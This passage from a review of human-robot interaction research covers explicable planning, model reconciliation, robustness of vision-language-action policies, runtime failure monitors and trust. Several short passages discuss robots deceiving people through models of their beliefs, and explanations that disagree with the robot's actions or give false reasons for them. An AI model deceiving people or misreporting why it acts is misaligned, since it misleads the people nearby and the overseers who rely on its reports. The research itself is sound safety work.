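where c(π) is the plan's real cost, π_H is the plan the person expects, and D is the distance between the two. The robot cannot simply carry out π_H, because the person may expect something impossible or very expensive.

Nobody can write D down directly, so Kulkarni and colleagues estimate it from three simpler distances, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Action distance** is the share of actions that the two plans do not have in common. If A and B are the two sets of actions, it equals 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
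- **Causal-link distance** makes the same comparison for links between actions, where one action creates a condition that the next one needs.
- **State-sequence distance** compares the situations that the two plans pass through, step by step.

One of their examples shows why a single distance is not enough. A self-driving car changes lane by making three small sideways moves and then switching on its indicator. People expect the indicator first and then the three moves. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0. The state-sequence distance compares the situations after each step, described here only by the car's position and whether its indicator is on. After the first step, the real car has moved over with its indicator off, while the expected car is still in place with its indicator on, so the two situations have nothing in common. The same is true after the second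 and third steps, but the situations match after the fourth, so the state-sequence distance is 3/4.

Study participants watched plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score is the share of its actions marked as explicable. A regression model learns to predict this score from the three distances, and the planner uses the prediction to guide its search.

The score can fall as a plan gets longer. A car that turns left and parks has two sensible actions out of two, but if it then switches on its left indicator, it has two out of three. So after finding a plan, the planner keeps searching for plans with better scores, up to a limit on plan cost.

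### What the ratings showed

For the car, 20 people with driving licences rated 40 simulated plans. They also answered questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the person's model from the majority answers. The best regression method explained 90% of the variation in scores. A simple linear method explained only 54%, so people's judgements were not a weighted sum of the three distances.

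The more telling test used 13 new driving problems. Ten people rated the plans, and on every problem they scored the explicable plan higher than the plan chosen only for efficiency. The explicable plan was less efficient on seven problems and equally efficient on the other six. On those six, the planner could have made the car's behaviour make more sense to people without losing any efficiency.

The second test used Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot that delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. Here the best regression method accounted for 75% of the variation. Nine people rated plans for eight new problems, and the explicable plans again scored higher. These plans were less efficient every time, because the robot made separate trips for the drink and the device. The raters gave their lowest scores to efficient plans that stacked a cup on a device.

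These results come from small groups who judged plans from simulations and pictures, with no robot beside them and nothing at stake. In the delivery study, an expert wrote the person's model and heavily penalised actions that people might see as risky, so the "expected" plan was also the careful plan. The raters may have been rewarding care as much as familiarity.

### The price of matching expectations

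Suppose the hospital robot can choose between two plans. Plan A, a single trip, takes 10 minutes and is 6 units from what the nurse expects. Plan B, with two trips, takes 12 minutes and is 1 unit away. The planner picks the plan with the lower value of time + w × distance, where the weight w sets how much the distance counts.

| Weight w | Plan A: 10 + 6w | Plan B: 12 + w | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
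| 0.2 | 11.2 | 12.2 | A |
| 0.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | Tie |
| 1 | 16 | 13 | B |

Plan B is the better choice when w exceeds 0.4, because it takes two extra minutes and reduces the distance from expectation by five units (2 ÷ 5 = 0.4). The weight w is therefore the number of extra minutes the hospital will accept to bring a plan one unit closer to expectation.

The number is meaningful only relative to the scale of the distance. If the engineers divided all distances by ten, the threshold would rise to 4. The formula also doesn't limit how high a cost the robot will accept. A third plan that matches the nurse's expectation exactly but has a cost of 30 would beat plan B once w exceeds 18, even if much of that cost represents the danger of spilling hot tea on someone.

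### When the expected plan is dangerous

The main objection to explicable planning is that the behaviour a person expects can be unsafe. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that hands a box to a person. The robot can put the box close to the person, next to a cup, or further away. The person expects it close by, and the robot should put it there if the cup is empty, but knocking over a full cup could cause an electric shock. The person may not notice whether the cup is full, and so expects the same placement in both cases. A planner that gives a large weight to the person's expectations may therefore put the box next to a full cup.

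Their solution replaces the weight with a limit. It works with policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation, and it measures each policy by its expected total reward. Let V_H be a policy's reward according to the person's model and V_R its reward according to the robot's own model. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest V_H, subject to

V_R(π, s) ≥ δ · V_R(π*, s) for every situation s,

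where π* is the best policy in the robot's own model and δ is a fraction chosen by the designer. With δ = 0.9, the robot may give up at most a tenth of the achievable reward to match expectations. Because the condition covers every situation, the robot can't meet it at the start and then break it halfway through.

In one simulated world, a robot walks to a goal beside a cliff. The edge is safe in the robot's model, but in the person's model the robot might slip. Walking along the edge earns 94 points and the longest detour earns 90, so the designer can set δ to about 90/94, or 0.957. With limits of this kind, the robot kept some distance from the edge without taking the longest detour.

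Hanni and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms finds every policy that no other permitted policy beats, and that a faster one finds a single such policy. The proofs take both models as given, so they don't guarantee good behaviour if the robot's own model is wrong about the cup.

They also tried the method on a real robot helping to set a table. The user expected the robot to put a napkin beside the plate, but its arm might have knocked over a vase of water that stood in the way. The best plan in the robot's own model put the napkin next to the vase, away from the user. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove round to the user's side and put the napkin beside the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first. Both plans met the expectation without the risky reach. The researchers specified the user's expectations themselves, so the test shows what the planner chooses but not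 how people would react.

The method's weakness is that it uses one reward figure for both delay and danger. In the cliff example, the limit lets the robot lose four points. Suppose the edge were slightly slippery after all, and a robot taking the direct route fell 2% of the time, at a penalty of 100 points. Its average would be 0.98 × 94 − 0.02 × 100, or about 90.1, still within the limit. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unsafe behaviour earns a low reward.

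In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) treat safety and explicability separately. Their robot learns by trial and error to behave as explicably as possible within two limits, one on safety cost and one on lost task performance. They tested this in simulation and on a robot arm. However, the safety limit applies to the average cost per run, so a limit of 1 would allow 99 harmless runs and one with a cost of 100. A hospital would still need the force limits and emergency stops of physical and functional safety to protect the patient in that one run.

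Matching expectations can also mislead people. If a user wrongly believes that the arm can reach past the vase, and the robot drives round to put the napkin beside the plate as expected, the user may go on believing it until the robot has no room to drive round. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn that a machine which models people's beliefs in order to conform to them can use the same model to deceive them. People's beliefs also change while the robot works, so *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) replaces the fixed model of the person with one that changes as the person watches.

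### Changing what the person expects

The robot can instead keep its plan and correct the person's model of the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this model reconciliation. In their example, the Fetch robot has to move a block. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan has four actions, which are pick up, tuck, drive and put down. A person who doesn't know the robot has to tuck expects only the other three, so the plan looks one action longer than necessary.

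An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model. Each change must agree with the robot's model, which rules out deliberate lies but not honest mistakes by the robot. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan becomes the cheapest one in the corrected model. The two models of Fetch differ on three facts:

- driving requires a tucked arm;
- driving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm lowers the torso.

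The robot could communicate all three, but the first is enough. Once the person knows that driving requires a tucked arm, they can see that the three-action plan won't work and that the robot's plan is the best available. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term "minimally complete" for the shortest explanation that achieves this, and they find it by searching through possible sets of changes.

The shortest explanation, the first fact alone, doesn't tell the person that the torso will come down, which matters if their hand is underneath. If they later learn that driving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, they will also think the robot's plan must fail. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the models can undo it in this way. Adding the third fact makes this one monotonic and warns the person about the torso.

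The group then tested such explanations on people in a 2018 study with the same main title. In the first part, 22 people explained routes through a damaged building to a teammate with an out-of-date map. When the researchers asked them only to show that the route was correct and the best available, they mostly passed on every difference between the maps. When the researchers also asked for as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations. Many added written comments, and they were more sure that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

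In the second part, 27 people played a commander outside the building and judged whether the robot's route was the best one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation were overwhelmingly right. Even when the route was already the best on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this was because the scoring encouraged caution and checking a route took effort. A plan that matches a person's model can therefore still need explaining, because people do not work out the best plan as a computer does.

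The study also put figures on the choice between conforming and explaining.

| Kind of plan | Average facts to explain | Average plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| In between | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fully expected | 0 | 16 |

Fully meeting people's expectations almost tripled the cost of the plan. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that weighs meeting expectations against explaining the plan. Suppose that explaining one fact costs e, in the same units as the plan. With the averages above, the robot should take its lowest-cost plan and explain it when e is below 2, take the intermediate plan when e is from 2 to 7.5, and do as people expect when e is higher. A nurse has little spare attention during an emergency, so e is high. The averages come from different sets of problems, so these thresholds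 only illustrate the method.

### Explaining before and during the work

A robot that explained every action would soon be tiresome. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes a rule for when a robot should explain itself. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions people expect next. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list, so that it does not explain the same step again. For example, a robot that is told to clean the kitchen and heads for the dishwasher should give the belief behind this (the dishwasher door is closed) and the intention (to open it). The rule assumes that one explanation is enough for the person to learn the pattern. The robot can keep a separate list for each user, which a hospital would need whenever a new nurse came on shift.

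The robot can also spread an explanation over the task, as *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) proposes. Each fact should shrink the gap between the cost of the robot's plan and the cost of the expected one, both measured in the person's model. For Fetch the gap is 4 − 3 = 1, and the fact about the tucked arm closes it. Sometimes several equally short explanations would close the gap. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value such explanations differently, so the robot can't choose between them just by counting facts.

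People also learn by watching. Some participants in the 2018 study left out facts that their teammate would pick up anyway: if the robot drives through a corridor marked as blocked, the corridor must be clear. This makes explanations after the event shorter, but it is no help to someone who needs the information beforehand. A person with a hand under Fetch's torso has to know that it will come down before it does. (Explanations and apologies after a failure serve another purpose, which is to repair trust.)

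### Lights, sounds, gaze and previews

A light or a short sound takes less attention than a sentence, and it can convey information that movement cannot. When the hospital arm from the cup handover stops in mid-air, the patient can learn nothing more from its path. If the patient knew that a certain light meant "waiting for you", they could tell that pause from a fault.

Speech can be more specific. *CoRI* (2025), a system that generates spoken announcements for robots in physical contact with people, distinguishes three things a person may need to know: what the robot intends overall, how it will move, and what the person should do. The scripted announcement used for comparison, "I'm moving towards your [body part]", gives only the direction, so a patient who hears it doesn't know whether to hold out a hand or keep still.

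A robot with a head can signal that it is about to reach for a cup by looking at it first, as a person would. But its gaze may also mislead people about what it can see, since a camera's field of view differs from a person's. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) addresses this by showing the limits of the robot's view in the user's surroundings. Augmented reality adds computer graphics to what a person sees, usually through a headset.

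The same technology can show where a robot is about to move. Designers may draw the path as a line, animate the movement in advance with a virtual arm, or mark the whole volume that the arm will pass through. *ReachVox* (2025) reviews several experiments on such previews. In one, Rosen and colleagues compared a three-dimensional preview in a headset with a flat display and with no preview, using 32 participants. People were faster and more accurate with the headset than with the flat display. In another, 20 people compared a work zone projected into the room with one shown in a headset, and found the projection more plausible. Visitors without a headset can also see a projection. Either kind of preview becomes wrong if the robot changes its plan and the display isn't updated.

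More information does not always help, as Belsare and colleagues found with their assistive arm. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that communicating every difference between the models can overload people and make them lose track of the situation.

Signals also depend on shared conventions. All 20 drivers in Kulkarni and colleagues' study wanted the car to use its indicator before changing lanes, but 11 said it should not do so when it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane. Drivers have learned what an indicator means before a lane change. They are less familiar with its use for a swerve, and people have even less experience to help them interpret a hospital robot's coloured ring.

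*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert panel at a congress of the engineering society SAE. The panel thought that robots in public spaces should show their intentions through movement and position, as a car does by its position in its lane, rather than rely on lights and buzzers. It also called for standard signals based on existing symbols. This advice is professional opinion, not an experimental result, and it suits a robot moving through a crowd better than a robot arm that has stopped above a bed.

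A signal can also come too late or conflict with the movement. A car may indicate only after it has changed lanes, or it may indicate right while edging left, so that other drivers have to decide which cue to believe. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) included such conflicts in an online experiment with a four-legged robot and 210 participants. Each participant watched ten of 78 short videos. The robot gave no signal, one signal, several that agreed or several that conflicted, using expressive movement, lights, text or sound. Participants predicted what it would do next and rated their confidence and trust. Measuring confidence separately from accuracy matters for safety because a pedestrian who is sure of a wrong guess may step in front of the robot, while one who is unsure may wait.

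### When the explanation and the action disagree

Language models let robots explain themselves in ordinary conversation. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, used one on a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup, the language model searches the robot's records to check whether they include this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object in the room, and whether some condition for the action is missing. The explanation comes from whichever check finds the problem. The robot doesn't need a full model of the user, because the question shows what the user believes.

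The user can also correct the robot. If it refuses to act because its record lists the microwave as closed, the user can reply that the microwave is open, and the system changes the record. This helps when the robot has misperceived the scene, but the system accepts the correction without checking it, so a mistaken user could introduce an error.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object. It was right about missing conditions 79% of the time and about how to recover from a failure 78% of the time. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a glossary of such names raised accuracy on missing conditions to 92%. The researchers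 have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown how often people would notice the wrong explanations.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to a model that received the camera image and general background but none of the robot's records, and told it to answer in the first person as the robot. It did considerably worse on every test. A system can therefore produce fluent explanations in the robot's voice without access to any record of what stopped it.

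The full system does better because its explanations come from the same records that permit or block the robot's actions. A learned policy may have no such link, so if it produces both a written plan and a series of movements, the two may disagree. Sinha and colleagues call such a conflict reasoning-action misalignment and argue that it undermines trust and makes failures harder to anticipate and debug. The robot may state a sensible plan and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons.

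A false explanation can be worse for the person nearby than no explanation. A patient who doesn't know where a robot arm is taking a hot drink may keep both hands back. If the robot says it will put the cup on the table but instead swings it over the bed, the patient may be reaching for a blanket at that moment.

Engineers could have the system compare the announced step with the movement it is about to make, and hold the arm still if they differ. That would catch a contradiction, but not a false reason for a correct action. Suppose the robot says it is leaving the tea out of reach because it is hot, when it actually puts every cup there because that is where the cups stood in its training data. The movement matches the statement and keeps the patient safe, so a tester would discover the problem only by giving the robot a cup of cold water and seeing whether it puts that out of reach too.

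## Why robots depart from expected behaviour and how this is detected

A robot that puts every cup where the cups stood in its training data will seem to behave sensibly until someone moves the table. It will then put the next cup in an odd place, although no part of it has broken. Other deviations begin in a sensor, a planner or a software update, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

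### Where deviations come from

Some deviations start when a robot has a wrong picture of its surroundings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists sensor drift and out-of-date estimates of the robot's state among the faults that can make an acceptable action unsafe. Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* gives examples from self-driving vehicles. On a straight road with few junctions, radar detects little more than two parallel lines, so each stretch looks alike and the vehicle can lose track of where it is. Parked cars can hide the kerb that a laser scanner uses to find the vehicle's sideways position. A robot's map can also be out of date. If staff have put a linen cupboard across a doorway since a hospital robot mapped the ward, the robot will drive up to the cupboard, stop and turn round, and a nurse won't know why it went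 there.

Abrupt replanning can surprise people even when the robot's information is correct. Suppose a planner always takes the route with the lowest score, and passing to the left of a bed scores 10.0 while passing to the right scores 10.2. A visitor shifts a chair, which adds 0.3 to the left-hand route, and the robot swings across to the right. If the visitor moves the chair back, the robot swings left again. Each choice is the best at that moment, but the robot looks indecisive to the visitor. Engineers can reduce this by letting the robot switch only when the new route's score is lower by some margin, say 1.0, or when something blocks the old route.

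Learned policies can also deviate from expected behaviour in situations outside their training data. Much of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action policies (VLAs), which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) examined one group of ten LIBERO tasks. In six of them, the target object stands in the same place in all 50 standard starting scenes, within a millimetre of its position in the training demonstrations. In one task, the researchers moved the target by 8 centimetres, which few people would consider a different task, and the policy X-VLA went from succeeding every time to failing every time.

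Small changes in wording can matter just as much. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It turned on a simulated stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". Some policies have the opposite fault and barely respond to the instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in an instruction, and older policies still tended to go for the soup.

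Many policies also choose their movements partly at random, so the same scene can produce different behaviour. They often compute a segment of, say, 50 actions and carry it out without taking in a new image before computing the next. If the new segment doesn't continue smoothly from the old one, the arm jerks at the join. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured this on a low-cost real arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. With π0.5, the arm typically paused for 0.17 seconds at each join, and the commanded joint angles jumped by about 2 degrees. With a diffusion policy trained on only 12 demonstrations, the jump was about 8 degrees.

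The same experiments show how an unnoticed detail in the training data can cause unexpected behaviour. The arm never started moving in 282 of 1,340 attempts. The demonstrations began with a few seconds before the human operator moved, and some policies seem to have learned to stay still. After the researchers removed this idle time, the diffusion policy failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts, compared with 106 of 110 before.

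### When an update breaks a habit

People adapt to a robot's quirks. A nurse may learn to leave the cup on the left of the tray because the arm picks it up more reliably from there. A software update can make that habit useless without worsening the robot's results in its developer's tests.

Ide and colleagues took a version of π0.5 that already handled the LIBERO benchmark and trained it further on a single task. On one such task, success stayed at 100% in the standard scenes, but when the target was in other places, it fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. A developer who checked only the standard scenes would release this update, and a nurse who kept the cup elsewhere would find that the arm now often failed.

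An update can also make users' habitual wording less effective. Watts and Cui found that naming an object's colour helped an earlier policy, π0, with unfamiliar objects, but only ever lowered success with π0.5. They tested the two policies on different sets of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a user who had learned to say "the black keyboard" to π0 could get worse results by saying it to π0.5. Neither study followed users through an update, so this effect is inferred from how the policies changed.

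An update that improves a robot can also surprise people. If its arm used to take four seconds to reach the bed rail and now takes two, a patient who has learned when to move a hand away will move it too late. No one would learn about the change in speed from release notes that list only new skills and higher success rates.

### Deviations in which the task still succeeds

A failure is not always a deviation. A nurse who knows that a robot arm regularly drops wet glasses will not be surprised when it drops another. A robot can also surprise people while doing what they asked. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a bag of crisps as planned but grips the bag so hard that it crushes the crisps.

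In the ball-and-basket experiments, the arm behaved oddly in many successful attempts. One policy, ACT, delivered the ball 150 times, but in 23 of those attempts the gripper first closed without the ball in it, and the arm had to try again. Another policy, SmolVLA, sometimes didn't move the arm at all, and when it did, it typically waited 3.6 seconds first. Someone standing beside the arm would notice the missed grasps and the delays, but a success rate doesn't record them.

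In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the path of the robot's hand in 15,000 simulated runs by four policies. They point out that two policies can both succeed while moving differently. But successful runs were about as far from demonstrations of the same task as those demonstrations were from each other, so their paths may be within ordinary variation. Comparing path shapes could still miss a pause in mid-air.

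### How consistently learned policies behave

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these measurements in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. They ran six publicly released policies through 6,000 standard LIBERO trials each, and all six succeeded between 96.5% and 98.1% of the time. They then ran each policy three times through all 10,030 variants of these tasks that Fei and colleagues had created by changing the camera position, lighting, background, layout, image noise, wording or starting pose of the arm.

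*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a policy on a real robot with camera positions it had seen in training and with new ones, on three tasks such as closing a laptop lid. The table shows these results alongside those of the smaller experiments. Wang and colleagues' averages leave out the variants with changed wording.

| Study and policy | What changed | Trials | Success before | Success after |
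|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, π0.5 | Camera, scene, image noise or starting pose | 6,000 standard; 10,030 variants run three times | 96.5% | 85.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, GR00T-N1.7 | The same | The same | 97.9% | 75.1% |
| Ide and colleagues, π0.5 | Target moved 4 to 12 cm | 1,620 with the target moved | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| Ide and colleagues, X-VLA | The same | The same | 97.8% | 22.1% |
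| Watts and Cui, π0.5 | "Stove" became "hot plate" | 50 per phrase | 100% | 2% |
| *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, real arm | New camera positions | 90 per condition | 89% | 53% |

Robot policies handle some kinds of change much better than others, which average success rates don't show. GR00T-N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA, succeeded 95% of the time under altered lighting but only 38% when the arm started in a different pose. Many policies also perform worse when instructions are reworded. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that policies with 97% to 99% success on standard instructions fell to between 46% and 76% on paraphrases.

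Newer policies succeed much more often under changed conditions than those of a year earlier. In Fei and colleagues' tests, π0 succeeded in only 16% of trials with a changed camera and 7% with a changed starting pose. Wang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 71% and 75% of trials with the same kinds of change, although the two teams ran their tests separately.

Repeating a trial without changing anything tests a different kind of consistency. In twelve pairs of sessions, researchers ran the same trained policies on the low-cost arm twice from the same ten ball positions. Of the 120 repeated placements, 40 switched between success and failure. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the average rate, the expected number of switches would have been 44. A success was therefore a poor guide to whether the next attempt from the same position would work.

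Yet averages over many trials barely change. For π0.5, the standard deviation across Wang and colleagues' three passes was about 0.3 percentage points. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) similarly found that when tests combining several changes were rerun, large effects recurred but some small differences did not. A hospital could know a robot's success rate to within a percentage point and still be unable to tell a patient whether a particular handover will work.

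All these studies measured whether the robot succeeded, without comparing its behaviour to what anyone present expected. They therefore miss cases where a robot succeeded in an unexpected way, and they may include failures that a bystander would have predicted.

### Detecting a problem while the robot runs

Developers can't remove every source of deviation, so many add a monitor that checks the policy while it runs. The monitor first scores how unusual the current situation is, based on the camera image in some systems and the robot's actions in others. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, describes a score for how much two successive action segments differ where they overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one detector for erratic movement and another for lack of progress, because an arm can move smoothly without advancing the task. The paper notes that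 sounding an alarm whenever either detector triggers may increase false alarms.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use a particularly simple score. From the policy's internal activations (the numbers that its network computes on the way from image to action), they estimate the share of the task still to be done, r. If successful runs last μ seconds on average, the share that should remain at time t is 1 − t/μ. The score is the difference:

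s(t) = r − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose a cup handover normally takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the estimated fraction remaining is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the robot is well behind.

Next, developers decide how high a score is too high. They apply the monitor to successful runs held back from training and note the highest score in each. With 99 such runs, they could set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. More refined methods vary the threshold over the course of the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this because scores rise and fall even when the task is going well.

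The 5% figure holds only if the new runs resemble the held-out ones, and a monitor matters most when they don't. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a threshold method of this kind. That method kept false alarms within the chosen limit in 57% to 71% of their experiments on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on new ones. Their own method sets no threshold when the data can't support the requested error rates, so a developer at least knows not to rely on the monitor.

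When the score crosses the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm that triggers a fallback behaviour, such as stopping, retrying or calling a person.

### One detector from start to finish

MIND, a detector that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues present in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), also uses a policy's internal activations. A second network breaks these activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The researchers name a feature "gripper near the bowl", for instance, if that description is true almost every time the feature is active. They then check the name on runs they didn't use to choose it.

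At each step, MIND records five numbers for every named feature. One shows whether the feature is active. Three show how much of the time it has been active over a short, a medium and a long window, and the last shows how often it has been switching on and off. The score is a weighted sum of all these numbers z:

s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The weights w come from a statistical model fitted to distinguish successful runs from the parts of failed runs after something has gone wrong. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold so that only a small, fixed share of the successful runs used for fitting would exceed it. An alarm sounds when the score stays above the threshold for several frames in a row, so a single noisy frame can't trigger it.

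Because the score is a sum, an engineer can see which features raised it. If the feature for "about to close the gripper" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the policy is closing the gripper too early.

The researchers tested MIND on π0.5 in simulation, moving and turning objects until 30% of attempts failed. MIND caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. Half of its alarms came within 10 steps of the point where the attempt went wrong, but the typical alarm gave no advance warning. A comparison monitor that used all the activations without named features caught 95% of the failures, with twice as many false alarms and a median delay of 25 steps.

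On a real robot arm putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version of the detector caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. The median alarm came two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm, which was roughly the moment of failure, since operators usually stepped in about two seconds after things went wrong. The samples are small, and the main version's results on the real arm were compatible with chance. In a cup-stacking task, the best version caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first.

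Podolinsky and colleagues tried to detect failures earlier by training their detector on the moments before a failure and leaving out what followed. This improved early warning in unfamiliar situations, but it is still poor. On types of task not included in its training, the detector scored 39 on a 100-point measure of early detection, compared with 30 for the strongest comparable learned detector.

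### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that looks excellent in a test with many failures can be a nuisance on a ward where failures are rare. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is the share of successful attempts that set it off. The table uses MIND's simulation results, d = 0.99 and f = 0.03, for 10,000 handovers.

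| Handovers that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the test | 2,970 | 210 | 93% |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 3% |

In the last row, staff would answer about 30 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real at that failure rate, the detector would have to go off in no more than about one of every 1,000 successful handovers.

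False alarms take up staff time. If each one also stops the arm, the patient sees 300 unexplained pauses. These pauses are themselves deviations, caused by the monitor, and they may lower trust in the robot.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates when stopping a robot's attempt and starting again saves time. In the main simulations, 11% to 14% of attempts failed, and a reset took as long as ten typical successful attempts. Even if a detector recognised every doomed attempt immediately, needless resets would waste more time than it saved once false alarms exceeded 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. For one real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, the limit was about 1% because it missed some failures and caught others late. It raised false alarms in 7% of successful attempts.

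The calculation includes time and resets but not injuries. A hospital that wants to prevent scalds would give much more weight to missed failures, and could reasonably accept more false alarms than these limits allow.

### Surprises that a failure detector misses

The run described earlier, in which the hospital arm pauses, swings left and then delivers the cup, would be labelled a "success" in a failure detector's training data. If developers set the alarm threshold using successful runs like this one, it will be too high for the pause to trigger an alarm. The detector will then treat the behaviour as normal for the robot, although a patient seeing it for the first time would not know that it is.

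Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress score comes closer to what is needed, since it compares the robot with an expected course and uses only successful runs. But the expected course is the average timing of earlier demonstrations, and it stays the same whoever is watching. The monitor also does not flag a robot that is ahead of schedule, so it would miss an arm that suddenly lunges and finishes early, even though that movement might well make a patient flinch.

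A detector of violated expectations would need a model of what the particular person expects. It could score how surprising a single movement is by reversing the sign of the predictability measure described earlier. The score would be −log P(a), where P(a) is the probability the person assigns to a being the robot's next movement. If an experienced nurse assigns a probability of 0.5 to a pause beside the rail and a new patient assigns it 0.01, the pause scores 0.7 for the nurse and 4.6 for the patient. With a threshold of 3, only the patient's score would raise an alarm.

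Developers would also have to set that threshold using runs that people found unremarkable, so they would need data such as people's startles, their corrections and the predictions they make before the robot moves. None of the detectors above used such data. An update to the robot could make both the data and the model out of date.

Timing matters even more here than in failure detection, because an alarm that follows the surprise is too late to prevent it. Policies that work in segments compute each segment before the arm begins to move, so a detector could check it first. At 30 actions a second, a segment of 50 actions covers about 1.7 seconds of movement. If the detector's score were too high, the policy could draw another segment at random, or the arm could signal before moving.

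### Falling back without startling anyone

An alarm's usefulness depends on the response it triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of each simulated run at regular intervals and tried different responses from the same moment. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 included a moment from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. Adding a short scripted recovery raised this to 34. With a policy that they had deliberately weakened, however, the script did worse than carrying on. Alarms were also often late. Among failures that had a moment when carrying on could still have worked, more than half of each monitor's alarms came after the last such moment.

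The script freezes the arm, lowers the gripper and opens it if it had been closing, then pulls back and lets the policy resume. That may work for a block on a table, but the hospital arm would lower a hot cup onto the bed and let go.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no response is safe in every situation, including stopping. An immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone. Even a physically safe stop can surprise people. If the arm goes rigid just as the patient takes hold of the cup, the patient may tug, spill the tea and pull away, even though the force stays within every limit. To the patient, the stop also looks exactly like the pause that first caused the trouble.

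A fallback should therefore be simple enough that people recognise it after seeing it once or twice. The arm might slow down over a second, keep the cup level and return it to the table by the same route each time, with the same light showing. An emergency stop would still have to override this if something got in the way.

Recognisable behaviour conflicts to some extent with effective repair. Podolinsky and colleagues built their detector to predict the type of failure so that the robot can choose between stopping, retrying and handing over to a person. This makes sense technically, but a patient can't be expected to learn a different movement for each type of failure. The two aims are easier to combine if the robot always responds with the same visible movement and chooses its repair only after the cup is back on the table. It should then wait for the patient or a nurse to tell it to continue,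 because the patient would still be surprised if the arm started moving again by itself.

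## How trust falls after a deviation and how it returns

After the hospital arm puts the cup back on the table, the patient has to decide whether to let it try again. An unexplained pause is a reason to trust the arm less, but how much less depends on things the patient can't see, such as whether it pauses once a year or once an hour. Trust may fall too far or not far enough, and it may return before the arm's performance justifies it.

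### Trust that fits the robot

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, such as delegating to a robot, monitoring it, overriding it or avoiding it. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A nurse who trusts a robot arm to carry a cup may still carry it by hand because that is quicker, and people sometimes obey robots they have rated as unreliable.

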